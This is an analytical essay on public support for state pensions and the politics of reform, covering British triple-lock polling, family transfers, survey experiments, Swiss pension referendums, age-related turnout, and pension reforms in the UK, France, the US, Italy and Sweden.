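Support among people under 30 was 53% in the first YouGov poll and 14% in AJ Bell's five years later, but much of that gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Canada Life and YouGov got very different answers within about a month of each other in 2021, when opinion can hardly have changed. Respondents often choose a cap or a smaller guarantee when offered one, and making the lock permanent is a much stronger commitment than keeping it. Few people at any age want to abolish the lock outright; only 6% of adults did in AJ Bell's survey.

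YouGov (2023) asked 2,810 adults whether the government should maintain the triple lock, and YouGov (2025) asked 5,019 almost the same question. If the results follow YouGov's usual order, from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", 66% wanted to keep it in 2023 and 65% in 2025, with 11% against both times. The share answering "definitely should" fell from 45% to 42%. Together with the 68% of 2021 and the 66% of 2026, these results show that public opinion has barely changed.

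YouGov's two age breakdowns suggest that support has fallen among the young, even though the total is stable, because they are only about a quarter of adults. Support fell from 53% of 18- to 29-year-olds in 2021 to 44% of 18- to 34-year-olds in 2026, while opposition rose from 12% to 21%. The share giving neither answer was 35% in both years, so opinion seems to have shifted from support to opposition. Including people in their early thirties should have raised the 2026 figure, because support generally rises with age. Each result is probably based on a few hundred young people and could be off by several points, and the two questions were similar but not identical.

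People who were 18 to 29 in 2021 were about 23 to 34 in 2026 and made up roughly two-thirds of the group polled that year. If their support had stayed at 53%, only about 22% of those aged 18 to 22 could have backed the lock in 2026. Either the newest adults are far more sceptical than the previous ones were, or the 2021 group became less supportive as it aged, contrary to the usual life-cycle explanation. Two polls are not enough to tell which is true.

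Young people who are active in politics may have moved further. *Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?*, published by interactive investor, reports a 2026 YouGov poll of 752 Labour Party members in which almost two-thirds of those aged 16 to 39 wanted to scrap the triple lock, and the same share of those over 65 wanted to keep it. Party members are a small and unusual group, and there is no earlier poll of them to show a trend. But they choose candidates and leaders, so young members' views could reach party policy well before most people their age have formed an opinion.

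## Household data and experiments: family ties and one's own old age

Many working-age Britons expect support for the old to fall, yet do not think today's retirees get too much. They may be thinking of their parents, or they may still hope for a pension themselves. Polls that ask only whether the government spends enough can't separate these motives. Comparing family budgets before and after a pension arrives helps somewhat, as do experiments that remind people of one motive or the other.

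### What a pension saves the children

A pension spares a worker the expense of supporting his parents and makes them better able to mind his children, help him buy a flat and leave him an inheritance. If he is fond of them, he also values their comfort for its own sake, as in Tabellini's model.

When pensions lead relatives to give less support, economists call the effect "crowding-out". Robert Jensen estimated it in South Africa, where the government steeply raised the pensions of Black South Africans as apartheid ended. He compared how the money sent by relatives changed for households with a member old enough to claim and for households without one. For each extra rand of pension, children living away from home sent about 0.25 to 0.30 rand less.

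That saving is small compared with what a pension costs workers. In the earlier example of three workers per retiree, everyone earns 100 and pays 20 towards a pension of 60. At Jensen's rate, the pension saves the retiree's children 15 to 18 between them, so three siblings save 5 or 6 each but pay 20 each. An only child nearly breaks even if one parent is alive and gains if both are. The remaining 70% or so of the pension makes the parents better off. Whether the children count that as a gain depends on their affection for their parents and on how much of the money comes back to them.

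Jensen's households were poor, and many relied on relatives who had left to find work. In a rich country few children send their parents money, so a slightly larger pension would save them almost nothing. Abolishing the pension would cost them far more, and today's gifts are a poor guide to what their parents would need then. In the United States, 59% of elderly widows lived with an adult child in 1940 and 18% lived alone. By 1990, 20% lived with a child and 62% lived alone. Kathleen McGarry and Robert Schoeni attribute nearly half of the rise in living alone to higher incomes, especially from Social Security. For many families, the pension probably replaced a shared home more than regular payments from children.

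South Korea changed later and faster, introducing a means-tested pension in 2008 and roughly doubling it in 2014. Estimates of crowding-out there vary, but most find that children reduced their support by much less than the state paid. Attitudes changed more than family support did. In the national statistics office's surveys, the share of people who thought the family should look after elderly parents fell from about 90% in 1998 to 27% in 2018. Most of that fall came before 2008, so the new pension can't have caused that part. Changing attitudes may instead have led to the pension, as voters asked the state to take over a duty they no longer wanted.

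Some pension money also goes to grandchildren. Esther Duflo found that young South African girls were better nourished if they lived with a woman who drew the pension, usually a grandmother. She found no such effect when a man drew it.

### Which way money moves in families

In Europe, money within families mostly passes from old to young. In the early rounds of SHARE, a survey of Europeans aged 50 and over, around a fifth of respondents had given a child 250 euros or more in the past year, and only a few per cent had received that much from one. Across ten of the countries, 58% of grandmothers and 49% of grandfathers had looked after a grandchild in the past year. The National Transfer Accounts, in which economists break down each country's earnings, taxes, gifts and consumption by age, also show family money passing from old to young in most rich Western countries. In Taiwan and South Korea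 around 2000, older people still received more from their families than they gave.

American families resemble European ones. ThinkAdvisor's *Americans Risk Future Financial Security to Support Family* (2025) reports that in a survey for the Alliance for Lifetime Income, an industry body, 17% of respondents supported an adult child aged 26 or over, 10% a grandchild and 7% a parent or in-law. Gurnon's *We Give Money to Kids, Help to Parents, Report Says* describes a Pew survey in which Americans were more likely to give money to grown children and time to ageing parents.

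These patterns partly result from pensions, which help retired parents afford to give, so the direction of gifts today is weak evidence of who would support whom without a pension. The gifts are unevenly spread. Grant, Green and Evans (2025) report in *Family Matters* that British parents who helped with a house purchase in 2019 gave more than £24,000 on average. But seven in ten British adults receive no financial support from their families, according to ILC-UK. Inheritances mostly reach people in their fifties and sixties, too late to help a young taxpayer with a mortgage. Many workers therefore get little cash back from their parents' pensions while they are young.

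A sense of duty may matter more. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether adult children have a responsibility to support an elderly parent in need, 81% of people under 40 said yes, against 75% of the middle-aged and 68% of those aged 60 or over. Only 52% of all respondents thought parents had the same duty to a grown child. Belief in a duty to parents was thus more common among the people most likely to pay than among those most likely to benefit, though a 30-year-old who affirms it may not have to act on it for decades. In Finland, too, older adults were more likely than their adult children to say that money for the elderly should come from the state.

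### Struggling relatives and public spending

To find out how relatives' finances affect people's views of public spending, Grant and colleagues surveyed 6,021 British adults in August 2022. Their main analysis covers the 4,458 who were 40 or over. Respondents rated how well close relatives in their late teens, twenties and thirties were doing financially, from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as struggling. About 24% had struggling relatives in that age group, and 15% had struggling relatives over 60.

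Respondents rated five policies for the young, covering education, childcare and housing, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The question included a warning that taxes might rise or other spending might fall. They rated a rise in the state pension on the same scale. Separately, they chose three priorities from ten areas of spending, four of which mainly helped the young and four of which mainly helped the old.

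The table compares people who had struggling relatives with people whose relatives of the same age were doing well. The figures allow for respondents' own age, income, savings and property, their view of the economy and their general attitude to taxes and spending. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Support for spending on the young (1–5) | Support for a higher state pension (1–5) | Chose at least one priority for the young | Chose at least one priority for the old |
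|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling relatives aged 18–39 | +0.24* | 0.00 | +12 points* | −8 points* |
| Struggling relatives aged 60 or over | −0.02 | +0.33* | −12 points* | +6 points* |

People favour the programmes that would help the relatives they worry about. Concern for one age group did not reduce support for the other when people could support everything, but it did when they were limited to three choices. This suggests that family ties soften conflict between the generations less when budgets are tight.

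The +0.33 effect is the closest the survey comes to testing whether family ties sustain pensions. It is moderate, about a third of the typical spread in people's answers, and applies only to the 15% who have struggling older relatives. People with no close relatives over 60 gave almost exactly the same answers on pensions as people whose older relatives were comfortable. Average support for a higher pension was 4.0 out of 5, so it was high even among people with no relative who needed the money. Family ties add some support but can't account for most of it. The "close relatives" may also include a husband or wife, whose pension is part of the respondent's own household income.

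Around three in ten of Grant and colleagues' respondents expected to give younger relatives significant help with housing or childcare over the next ten years. Allowing for this expectation weakened the links between struggling young relatives and political views by between 1% and 37%, so most of the effect seems to come from concern rather than fear of the expense. If adult children feel the same way about their parents, affection matters more than the money a pension saves them. This inference is uncertain because the survey tested the motive only for help to the young. A single question about the next decade is also a rough measure of what relatives might cost, which makes the financial motive look weaker than it is.

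Respondents' own finances don't explain the link between their relatives' hardship and their views. Nor does a general liking for public spending, because then respondents with struggling young relatives would also have been more likely to support higher pensions. But the survey can't show that a relative's hardship changed anybody's mind, because people who already believe that Britain neglects the young may be quicker to describe a nephew as struggling. Respondents' judgements did have some basis in fact, since parents whose eldest child had a degree and a home rated their young relatives about 1.4 points higher than parents whose child had neither. Following the same people for years, and checking whether their views change when a relative loses a job, would give stronger evidence.

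One experiment supports the view that older people don't see politics as a contest with the young. Serra showed British voters appeals to young people adapted from the 2019 Labour and Conservative manifestos, and the appeals did not reduce older voters' support for the parties. Concern for children and grandchildren would explain this result, but so would indifference.

### One's own future or one's family

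Researchers can't randomly assign people poorer parents, but they can randomly assign what people think about before answering a question. A British survey experiment reportedly did this to compare family ties and one's own old age as sources of support for pensions. Asking young people to think of their own future pension did not raise their support for spending on the old, while a message that such spending relieves families did. The result has circulated secondhand and deserves little weight until its sample and effect sizes are clear, since a small sample could easily miss a modest effect. It is still plausible, because thinking about their future pension may remind young people of their doubts about ever getting one.

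Chen, North and Zhang found that thinking about one's own old age can improve attitudes towards older people. They started from the idea that pensions make the young resent the old, because both groups draw on the same money. In nearly 70,000 responses from two international surveys, people in countries with a higher public pension rate held more negative attitudes towards older people. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because such countries differ in many other ways. In a second study, they reminded participants that pension money is scarce and that the generations compete for it, which made participants more negative about older people. In a third, they used software that ages a photograph to make people imagine their future selves, and attitudes to older people improved even when pensions were scarce.

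The two results can both be right. Seeing an aged photograph of oneself makes an old person seem less like a stranger, whereas a reminder about a pension prompts people to work out whether they would gain from it, and a 25-year-old may find that he would lose. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Chen and colleagues asked about attitudes to older people and the British experiment asked about support for spending. People can feel warmer towards the old and still oppose a higher tax. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts, and voters who have just seen their own faces aged are in an unusual frame of mind.

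Self-interest affects opinion when a pension proposal makes clear who gains. In spring 2022, Prosser, Larner and Fernández-Roldán Díaz showed 3,041 people one of three invented proposals for *Self-interest, Sociotropy and Social Policy*. Each would raise the basic state pension by 10% for people with household incomes below a limit of £14,999, £29,999 or £49,999. People under the limit in the proposal they saw liked it better than people above it, and the gap narrowed as the limit rose. But a 35-year-old's income is a poor guide to his income at 70. Some younger respondents may have reacted to being included without working out what they would receive in old age.

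Laboratory work on family dependence has so far dealt with unemployment. *Dependency Status and Demand for Social Insurance* (Ahlquist, Hamman and Jones 2015) found that people who depended on someone else's income were more willing to support unemployment insurance, while people who depended on each other equally were not. With pensions, the retired parent is the dependent one. The experiment therefore helps to explain why parents would want a public pension, but it doesn't test whether the children who might have to support them want one too.

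Some supporters appear to be motivated mainly by something other than family ties or their own old age. In British focus groups described in LSE's *Britain's politicians should take note*, people wanted to protect pensions partly for themselves and their parents, but also because they thought older people in general needed and deserved the money. When asked where extra welfare spending should go, people born between 1980 and 2000 were three times as likely to choose pensions as unemployment benefits, even though youth unemployment was very high and many of them were far more likely to need unemployment benefits soon than a pension.

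### Voters without children or living parents

Whether a worker has a retired parent depends largely on his age. If parents are 30 years older than their children, retire at 65 and die at 85, a worker has retired parents from age 35 to 55. In the invented country used earlier to explain Browning's argument, with savings earning 2%, a pension becomes a good deal for the worker at about 37. His two reasons to support pensions therefore begin at nearly the same age, and when his parents die, his own pension is ten years away. The death of parents should do little to weaken a majority for pensions, because most workers are close to retirement when it happens.

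The explanation is weaker for younger adults. On the same assumptions, a person's grandparents are retired while he is between 5 and 25, so from 25 to 35 he has no pensioner in the direct family line and would do better by saving privately. Real families vary more, and many people of 30 have a living grandmother. But if relatives and self-interest were all that mattered, this age group should be much more hostile to pensions than it is.

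Childless people can't count on children for help in old age, so a public pension is worth more to them, though other people's children pay for it. Of Britons aged 40 or over, 30.9% told Grant and colleagues that they had no close relatives aged 18 to 39. Their support for spending on the young was 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale than that of people whose young relatives were struggling. As birth rates fall, more old people will have no young relatives and therefore no family reason to spare the young. Childless retirees have kept their own pensions. France and Germany add to the pensions of people who raised children, but childless workers still earn a pension under the same general rules.

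Childless voters might still support spending on children if they saw it as an investment in their own pensions. Gassmann and Timár (2025), in *Public spending on families in aging populations*, designed an experiment to test this with a target of 7,000 people in Germany and Hungary. One group would watch a two-minute video on how family policies help parents and children now, another would watch a video on how these policies help pay for future pensions, and a third would watch no video. Gassmann and Timár would then ask respondents, among other things, whether they supported spending more on families at the expense of pensions. They expected the pension video to work best on young childless people, who gain nothing directly from family benefits. They had not posted results when they last updated the trial's registration in August 2025.

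## Referendums and elections: what happens when pensions are put to the vote

Unlike an opinion poll, a vote on a pension law is binding, counts only the people who turn out, and makes them accept or reject the whole proposal, including the parts they dislike. Switzerland holds more such votes than any other country because its citizens can call a referendum on any federal law or propose changes to the constitution. In most other democracies, people can only vote for or against parties that each stand for many policies.

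### Swiss votes on pensions

Swiss voters, then all men, approved the national pension law in 1947 with 80% of the vote. Votes on later proposals have been closer.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Raise women's pension age from 62 to 64, split contributions between spouses, credit years spent raising children | Accepted, 60% for |
| 1998 | Cancel the rise in women's pension age and keep the rest | Rejected, 60% against |
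| 2004 | Raise women's pension age to 65, reduce survivors' pensions, raise value-added tax | Rejected, 68% against |
| 2016 | Raise state pensions by 10% | Rejected, 59% against |
| 2017 | Raise women's pension age to 65, lower workplace pensions, raise value-added tax | Rejected, 53% against |
| 2022 | Raise women's pension age to 65, compensate women close to retirement | Accepted, 50.5% for |
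| March 2024 | Pay a thirteenth monthly pension every year | Accepted, 58% for |
| March 2024 | Raise everyone's pension age to 66 by 2033, then link it to life expectancy | Rejected, 75% against |

Bello and Galasso (2018), in *The Politics of Aging and Retirement*, compared the results of the 1995, 1998 and 2017 votes in more than 2,000 municipalities with the ages of their citizens, allowing for income, turnout and differences between cantons. Where the share of citizens aged 50 to 61 was ten percentage points higher, and the share aged 30 to 49 ten points lower, support for the higher pension age was 2 to 3.5 points lower. Support was about 4 to 5 points higher where the share under 30 was ten points higher, and 1.6 to 2.9 points higher where the share over 67 was ten points higher. These effects are small, since the share aged 50 to 61 typically varies by only about three points between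 municipalities.

Surveys of voters show the same resistance among the women who stood to lose. In all three surveys, women aged 50 to 61 were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely than women aged 30 to 49 to support the higher pension age. The surveys were small, and only the 2017 difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Men aged 50 to 61, who lost nothing themselves, did not differ clearly from younger men, although many had wives who would have to work longer.

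The evidence that retirees favour a higher pension age is weaker. In the surveys, they were clearly more supportive only in 1995. Bello and Galasso also ran their calculation on a 2017 vote about corporate tax, where age should not matter. The share of people in their fifties made no difference to that vote, which strengthens the main finding. But municipalities with more people over 67 were also more likely to approve the tax reform, so their support for a higher pension age may reflect something else about those places.

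Support for a higher women's pension age fell from 60% in the 1990s to 47% in 2017. Bello and Galasso estimate that growth in the share of voters aged 50 to 61 explains 7% to 10% of that fall, or about one point. Most of the rest probably came from the other measures in the 2017 package. In 1998 left-wing voters were about 20 points less likely than centrists to support the higher age, but in 2017 they were about 23 points more likely to support the reform. The 2017 package also raised new state pensions by 70 francs a month, which the left wanted and much of the right opposed, so its defeat does not clearly show that voters rejected the higher pension age. The 1998 vote is much easier to interpret because it asked only whether to undo the rise.

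Wording can affect the vote even on a straightforward question. In November 2000 the Swiss rejected two practically identical proposals against later retirement, but by different margins. Bütler and Maréchal, whose study Bello and Galasso cite, suggest that the titles on the ballot caused the difference.

The two votes of March 2024 were held on the same day. Trade unions had proposed the thirteenth pension, which raises a retiree's yearly income by a twelfth, and the youth wing of the Free Democrats, a centre-right party, had proposed the higher pension age. A survey after the vote put support for the extra pension at around 40% among voters under 35 and more than three-quarters among those over 65. Polls during the campaign suggested that people approaching retirement were the most hostile to the higher age and retirees the least, but the proposal lost by three to one, so it must have been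 unpopular at nearly every age. People in their fifties and early sixties were therefore on the winning side both times, with retirees on the extra pension and with most workers on the pension age, which is the position of Browning's middle-aged voter.

Swiss voters rejected a 10% pension increase in 2016 but accepted an 8% increase in 2024. Ageing can't explain the change, because the electorate had aged only slightly. Prices and health insurance premiums had risen sharply between the votes. Many Swiss employees also receive a thirteenth month's salary, so a thirteenth month's pension sounded fair. The proposal didn't specify who would pay, which gave voters little more reason to consider the cost than people answering a poll.

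### Turnout by age

Old people vote more than young people in most democracies. If people over 65 are a share $s$ of adults, and their turnout is $t_o$ while average turnout is $t$, they cast a share

$$v = s \times \frac{t_o}{t}$$

of the votes. The table applies this to three national elections, using a survey by the US Census Bureau, estimates by the pollster Ipsos for Britain and official figures for Japan. The population shares and the last column are approximate.

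| | Turnout of the youngest, % | Turnout of over-65s, % | Average turnout, % | Over-65s as % of adults | Over-65s as % of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | 51 (18–24) | 74 | 67 | 23 | 26 |
| Britain, 2019 | 47 (18–24) | 74 | 61 | 24 | 29 |
| Japan, 2021 | 37 (20–29) | 64 | 56 | 34 | 39 |

Higher turnout adds three to five percentage points to older people's share of the vote. On Sanderson and Scherbov's forecast, that equals the effect of about a decade of ageing in Japan, but retirees are still well short of a majority. Japanese turnout peaks among people in their sixties and falls after 70, so this advantage may shrink as the electorate gets very old. People in their fifties also vote more than the young, so the effect of turnout also depends on which side they take.

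Higher turnout doesn't always change the result. In the average Swiss municipality, 39% of citizens voted in 1995 and 56% in 1998, yet about 60% of voters backed the higher pension age both times.

### How Britain's triple lock ratchets

From 1980, British governments raised the basic state pension only in line with prices. Because wages grew faster, the pension fell from 26% of average full-time earnings in 1979 to about 16% in the 2000s. The Conservatives won three elections after making this change, and Labour won three while keeping it. The pension's gradual decline lost governments much less support than the increase of April 2000, when low inflation produced a rise of only 75p a week. Retirees found the sum insulting, and their anger became serious. Labour then promised increases of at least 2.5%.

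*From triple lock to family support* (Arslanagić-Little and Żeber, 2026) traces the triple lock to the Liberal Democrats' 2010 manifesto. If earnings always grew faster than prices and by more than 2.5%, the lock would only link pensions to wages. The extra cost comes from years when they don't, because the pension then rises faster than wages and the lock never reverses the gain.

The table starts with a wage and a pension both at 100 in April 2022. The growth rates used to set the increases come from *The triple lock* (Cribb, Emmerson and Karjalainen, 2023), Fidelity's *What would the state pension be worth without the triple lock*, and *What are the effects of the 'triple lock'* (2025) by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute. The last column applies the rule the government now plans for 2030 as if it had been in force from the start.

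| April | Inflation, % | Earnings growth, % | Wage | Pension, triple lock | Pension, 2030 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2023 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 105.5 | 110.1 | 110.1 |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 114.5 | 119.5 | 117.5 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 119.2 | 124.4 | 120.4 |
| 2026 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 124.9 | 130.3 | 125.0 |

In 2023 the pension rose with prices, which protected retirees while wages fell behind. Over the next three years workers recovered their loss, and retirees, who had lost nothing, received the same increases. By 2026 the pension had risen 4.4% more than wages, and steady growth after that would not remove the difference. Under the 2030 rule the pension still rises with prices when wages fall behind, but it then grows more slowly than wages until the gap closes.

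From 2010 to 2023, the triple lock raised pensions by 60%, while prices rose by 42% and earnings by 40%, Cribb and colleagues calculate. The state pension now costs £154 billion a year, £16 billion more than if it had followed earnings since 2010 (IFS 2026). Willetts (2025) points out in *The triple lock has been far more damaging than I ever feared* that the original forecast was an extra £5.2 billion by 2029–30. The overshoot came from unstable prices and wages, so retirees' greater voting power can't explain it. Politicians misjudged the cost of the formula when they adopted it, then found it difficult to withdraw.

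Willetts, a former Conservative minister, writes that the main parties have promised to keep the triple lock at every election since 2015, although in 2017 Theresa May's Conservatives promised it only until 2020 and proposed dropping the 2.5% guarantee afterwards. They also wanted to means-test the winter fuel payment and make more people pay for care at home. May lost her majority, and the small Northern Irish party whose votes she needed made her keep both the triple lock and the fuel payment. The care proposal probably did the most damage, but the parties seem to have concluded that cutting pensions is risky too. When all the parties make the same promise, voters cannot use an election to show whether they care about it.

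### The winter fuel payment

The winter fuel payment is a yearly sum of £200 or £300 that Britain used to give nearly every pensioner household. In July 2024, weeks after Labour won a general election, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restricted it in England and Wales to pensioners on means-tested benefits. The number of recipients fell from over 11 million to about 1.5 million, which was expected to save about £1.4 billion a year. Labour's manifesto had not mentioned the change.

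Many Labour MPs and candidates blamed the cut for the party's poor results in the local elections of May 2025. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that month that the government would ease the cut, and in June Reeves restored the payment to everyone of pension age with an income up to £35,000. About nine million people in England and Wales qualified again, and the government kept only about a third of the saving.

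Earned entitlement can't easily account for the strength of the reaction, because the payment was small beside the state pension and contributions had never earned anyone a right to it. But the loss was immediate and visible, and it hit people already retired, including some only just above the income limit for benefits. Labour's MPs believed the cut had lost the party many votes, and that was enough to change the policy, although Labour was losing support for other reasons too and the local results don't show how many votes the cut lost.

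### The plan for 2030

On 29 September 2026 Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, told the Labour conference that the triple lock would stay for the rest of this parliament and change from April 2030. *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030* (Self, 2026) reports that the savings are to help fund a National Care Service. Pensions would still rise each year by at least inflation or 2.5%, and by more if needed to keep them at the same share of earnings as in 2029–30, a share the government expects to be a record. According to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?*, the triple lock is only a policy, but the law requires pensions to rise at least as fast as average earnings each year. The government needs a new law because the new rule would break that requirement in years like 2024 in the table.

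Unlike the winter fuel cut, the plan takes nothing from anyone's present income, starts after the next general election, and pays for care that older people use. Current retirees may not be the main losers. Phil Mawhinney of the charity Age UK argues in LBC's *Does Gen X need the triple lock?* that people now aged 45 to 61 have the most to fear from a less generous pension, because they have saved less for retirement and more of them will be renting. The Swiss votes suggest that this group would resist, but a loss that builds up slowly after 2030 is much harder to notice than two more years of work.

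The first polls were favourable. YouGov found that 66% of Labour voters and 67% of Liberal Democrats supported using the savings for a care service, against 37% of Conservatives and 27% of Reform UK voters. Conservative and Reform voters are older on average than Labour's, so the figures suggest more resistance among older people, though party loyalty would produce a similar gap. YouGov's May poll had already found young adults less attached to the triple lock than the rest of the public. Voting intentions showed no immediate backlash. Survation's *Where will the public land on Andy Burnham’s Triple Lock changes* (2026) put Labour five points ahead of Reform in a poll of 1,548 adults taken within hours of the speech. Few people could have understood the new rule by then, and party conferences often lift a party's support briefly.

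In October Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, defended the plan in the House of Commons. Ministers expect it to save £15 billion a year by the end of the next decade and around £50 billion by 2050, according to Meakin-Durrant and James in *Triple lock reform ‘right answer to difficult question’, says Pat McFadden*. The Conservatives accused Burnham of "ditching" the lock to raise money for care. The IFS welcomed the change but called the estimated savings very uncertain. They depend on how unstable wages and prices turn out to be. The government has promised to legislate in this parliament but had not introduced a bill when Full Fact assessed the pledge. A party that wins the next election on a promise to restore the triple lock could still do so before anyone's pension changes.

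### France's pension age

Emmanuel Macron won re-election in April 2022 after promising to raise the French pension age from 62 to 65, though he softened the proposal during the campaign. Many people voted for him in the second round mainly to keep out the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen, so his victory is weak evidence of what voters thought about pensions. Two months later his allies lost their majority in parliament.

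In January 2023 the French government proposed gradually raising the pension age to 64. Between January and June the unions called 14 days of protest, the largest of which drew 1.3 million people by the police count and 3.5 million by the unions'. Polls found that around two-thirds of the public opposed the change. Unsure of a majority, the government used a constitutional rule that lets a bill pass without a vote unless parliament dismisses the government. It survived the no-confidence motion that followed by nine votes, and the pension age began to rise that September.

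French retirees kept their pensions under the reform, and polls showed them roughly evenly split on it, while large majorities of working-age people opposed it. That pattern is close to Wigger's model, in which workers of every age disagree with retirees about the pension age. It fits the Swiss data less well, since municipalities with more people in their twenties were more willing to accept later retirement. French workers in their twenties may have disliked having to work longer, the way the government passed the law, or Macron himself, and it is hard to separate these reasons using the polls.

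The government weakened the reform once it needed votes in parliament. After the snap election of 2024 left no party or alliance with a majority, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu offered in October 2025 to suspend the rise in the retirement age if the Socialists agreed not to bring down his government. Parliament approved the suspension that December, freezing the age at 62 years and nine months until January 2028, after the next presidential election. People born between 1964 and 1968 can retire up to three months earlier than the reform allowed. The government had also wanted to freeze existing pensions for 2026, but parliament refused. People too young to benefit from either decision will pay much of the cost.

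Young people protested in large numbers in the autumn of 2026, in Germany, Italy and Spain as well as France. Hemerijck and Mushövel say they wanted better education and more affordable housing. Hemerijck and Mushövel themselves connect these demands to pensions, arguing that welfare states that favour the old leave too little for the young and that Macron's failure to reach a pension agreement with unions and employers squeezed French education. They may be right about the budget, and some of the marchers probably agreed with them, but people can want cheaper housing without wanting smaller pensions. In Germany's 2025 pension dispute, by contrast, young members of parliament directly attacked the cost of the pension law.

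## Reform laws: how current retirees are spared

In most of the large pension cuts of the past fifty years, parliaments adopted a less generous rule, exempted people already drawing a pension, and phased the rule in by year of birth or length of service. The schedules in these laws show which generations bore the cuts and when the savings arrived. They also help explain how average pensions can shrink for decades with little protest from pensioners.

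### Three reforms and their schedules

In early 1983 Social Security was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. Congress responded partly by raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. The age rises by two months for each birth year from 1938 to 1943, stays at 66 for people born up to 1954, and then rises again until it reaches 67 for people born in 1960 or later. They can still claim at 62, but they get 70% of the full pension instead of 80%. At any given claiming age, the change cuts their pension by about 13%.

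Italy's 1995 reform replaced a pension formula based on late-career pay, worth roughly 2% of the final wage for each year worked, with one based on lifetime contributions. Workers with at least 18 years of contributions at the end of 1995 kept the old formula. Those with fewer kept it only for the years they had already worked, and people who started work from 1996 got only the new one. By a rough calculation from the law's original figures, a worker who retires at 57 after 35 years, and whose pay grows as fast as the economy, gets 70% of his final wage under the old formula and 55% under the new one. If he had 17 years of contributions at the end of 1995, he gets 62%. With 18 years, he would get the full 70%, an extra 8% of his final wage every year for life. In a union ballot of workers and pensioners, nearly two-thirds approved the reform.

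Sweden's parliament agreed on the principles of its reform in 1994 and passed the law in 1998. The law replaced a pension based on a worker's best 15 years with one based on lifetime contributions. People born before 1938 stayed under the old rules. Those born in 1938 got 20% of their pension under the new rules, and the share rose by 5 percentage points with each birth year until it reached 100% for people born in 1954.

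The table shows how much of each change fell on people of different ages when the law passed. The American column gives the share of the two-year rise in the pension age that applied to them, and the Swedish column gives the share of their pension that came under the new rules. The Italian column gives the share of a career from age 20 to 57 that came under the new formula.

| Age at the reform | United States 1983, % | Italy 1995, % | Sweden 1998, % |
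|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 45 | 8 | 0 | 95 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 | 50 | 59 | 100 |
| 25 | 83 | 86 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Swedes in their fifties bore far more of the change than Americans or Italians of the same age, perhaps because five parties had backed Sweden's reform and voters could do little to punish any of them for it.

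American retirees did lose some money under the 1983 reform. The higher pension age could not save money before 2000, when people born in 1938 turned 62, but Social Security needed money in the summer of 1983. Congress therefore brought forward increases in the payroll tax, made up to half of better-off retirees' benefits taxable, and permanently moved the yearly benefit increase from July to January. With prices rising by 3.5%, the six-month delay cost a retiree about 1.75% of a year's pension. The programme's actuaries expected the delay to supply about a quarter of the money needed up to 1989, while the higher pension age supplied about a third of the long-run saving.

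Raising the pension age also limits the number of voters who draw a pension. Sanderson and Scherbov calculate that if the age rose by about a month each year, roughly the pace of the American law, people of pension age would make up 24% instead of 29% of the voting-age population in the United States in 2050, and 32% instead of 39% in Germany.

### The cost of exempting older people

Suppose the invented country used to explain Browning's argument, whose median voter is 52, wants to cut its pension spending from 100 a year to 90. It could cut every pension by 10% at once, cut only the pensions of people who have not yet retired, or cut only the pensions of people under 52. Each choice eventually saves 10 a year, and the government lowers contributions as spending falls. In the table, people gain if the lower contributions are worth more to them than the lost pension, assuming savings earn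 2%.

| Who takes the 10% cut | Saved in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Total over 30 years | Voters who gain, % | Lose, % | Unaffected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| People not yet retired | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 205 | 12 | 57 | 31 |
| People under 52 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 76.5 | 0 | 49 | 51 |

The more people a reform exempts, the more it has to cut everyone else's pensions. To save 300 over thirty years, the government would have to cut those pensions by 15% if it spared only current retirees, and by 39% if it spared everyone aged 52 and over.

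Selfish voters would reject both a cut for everyone and a cut limited to people still working. Exempting everyone aged 52 or older leaves a bare majority unharmed, but the only people who gain are now 15 or younger, too young to vote. They will pay lower contributions for most of their careers. Such a reform therefore probably needs a crisis to pass. The United States passed its reform when its pension fund was about to run out, Italy when it was trying to qualify for the euro, and Sweden after a deep recession.

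If voters in the example accept that somebody has to lose, selfish workers would rather cut everyone's pension than only their own. They lose the same pension either way, but their contributions fall sooner if current retirees also take a cut. Workers are 69% of this electorate, so they could outvote the retired. Parliaments usually spare current retirees instead. One explanation is that they also exempt workers close to retirement, who then side with the retired. The American law spared everyone over 45, who were about two-fifths of adults and a larger share of those who voted, and the Italian law spared many people in their late thirties. But workers may also want to protect retirees for other reasons, such as affection for their parents or a belief that pensioners have earned the money.

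The same delays appear in more realistic projections. OTS's *Österreich braucht einen neuen Generationenvertrag* (2026) summarises a study of Austria that an insurer and a campaign group for pension reform commissioned from the research institute EcoAustria. In its projections, smaller yearly pension increases save money fastest, a higher pension age saves most in the medium term, and lower entitlements for each year worked help only in the long run. Combining all three, with yearly increases half a percentage point smaller from 2029 to 2036, would bring public pension spending in 2080 to 14.8% of GDP instead of 17.4%.

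### Reasons for sparing the retired

The most common defence of grandfathering is that retirees cannot adjust. In the example, a 25-year-old who pays 20% of his wage in contributions could replace the lost pension by saving another 1.2% of his pay until he retires. A 55-year-old would have to save 6.7%, and an 80-year-old could only spend less. This is a good reason to announce a cut in advance, but a weaker one to exempt everyone already retired, because some retirees have large savings and could absorb a cut more easily than a low-paid worker. Even with notice, many young people will not save the extra money.

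Loss aversion is another reason reforms spare current retirees. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. A retiree whose pension is cut loses money he is used to having. A 25-year-old has never received a pension and may not expect much of one, so he may hardly see a cut to his future pension as a loss.

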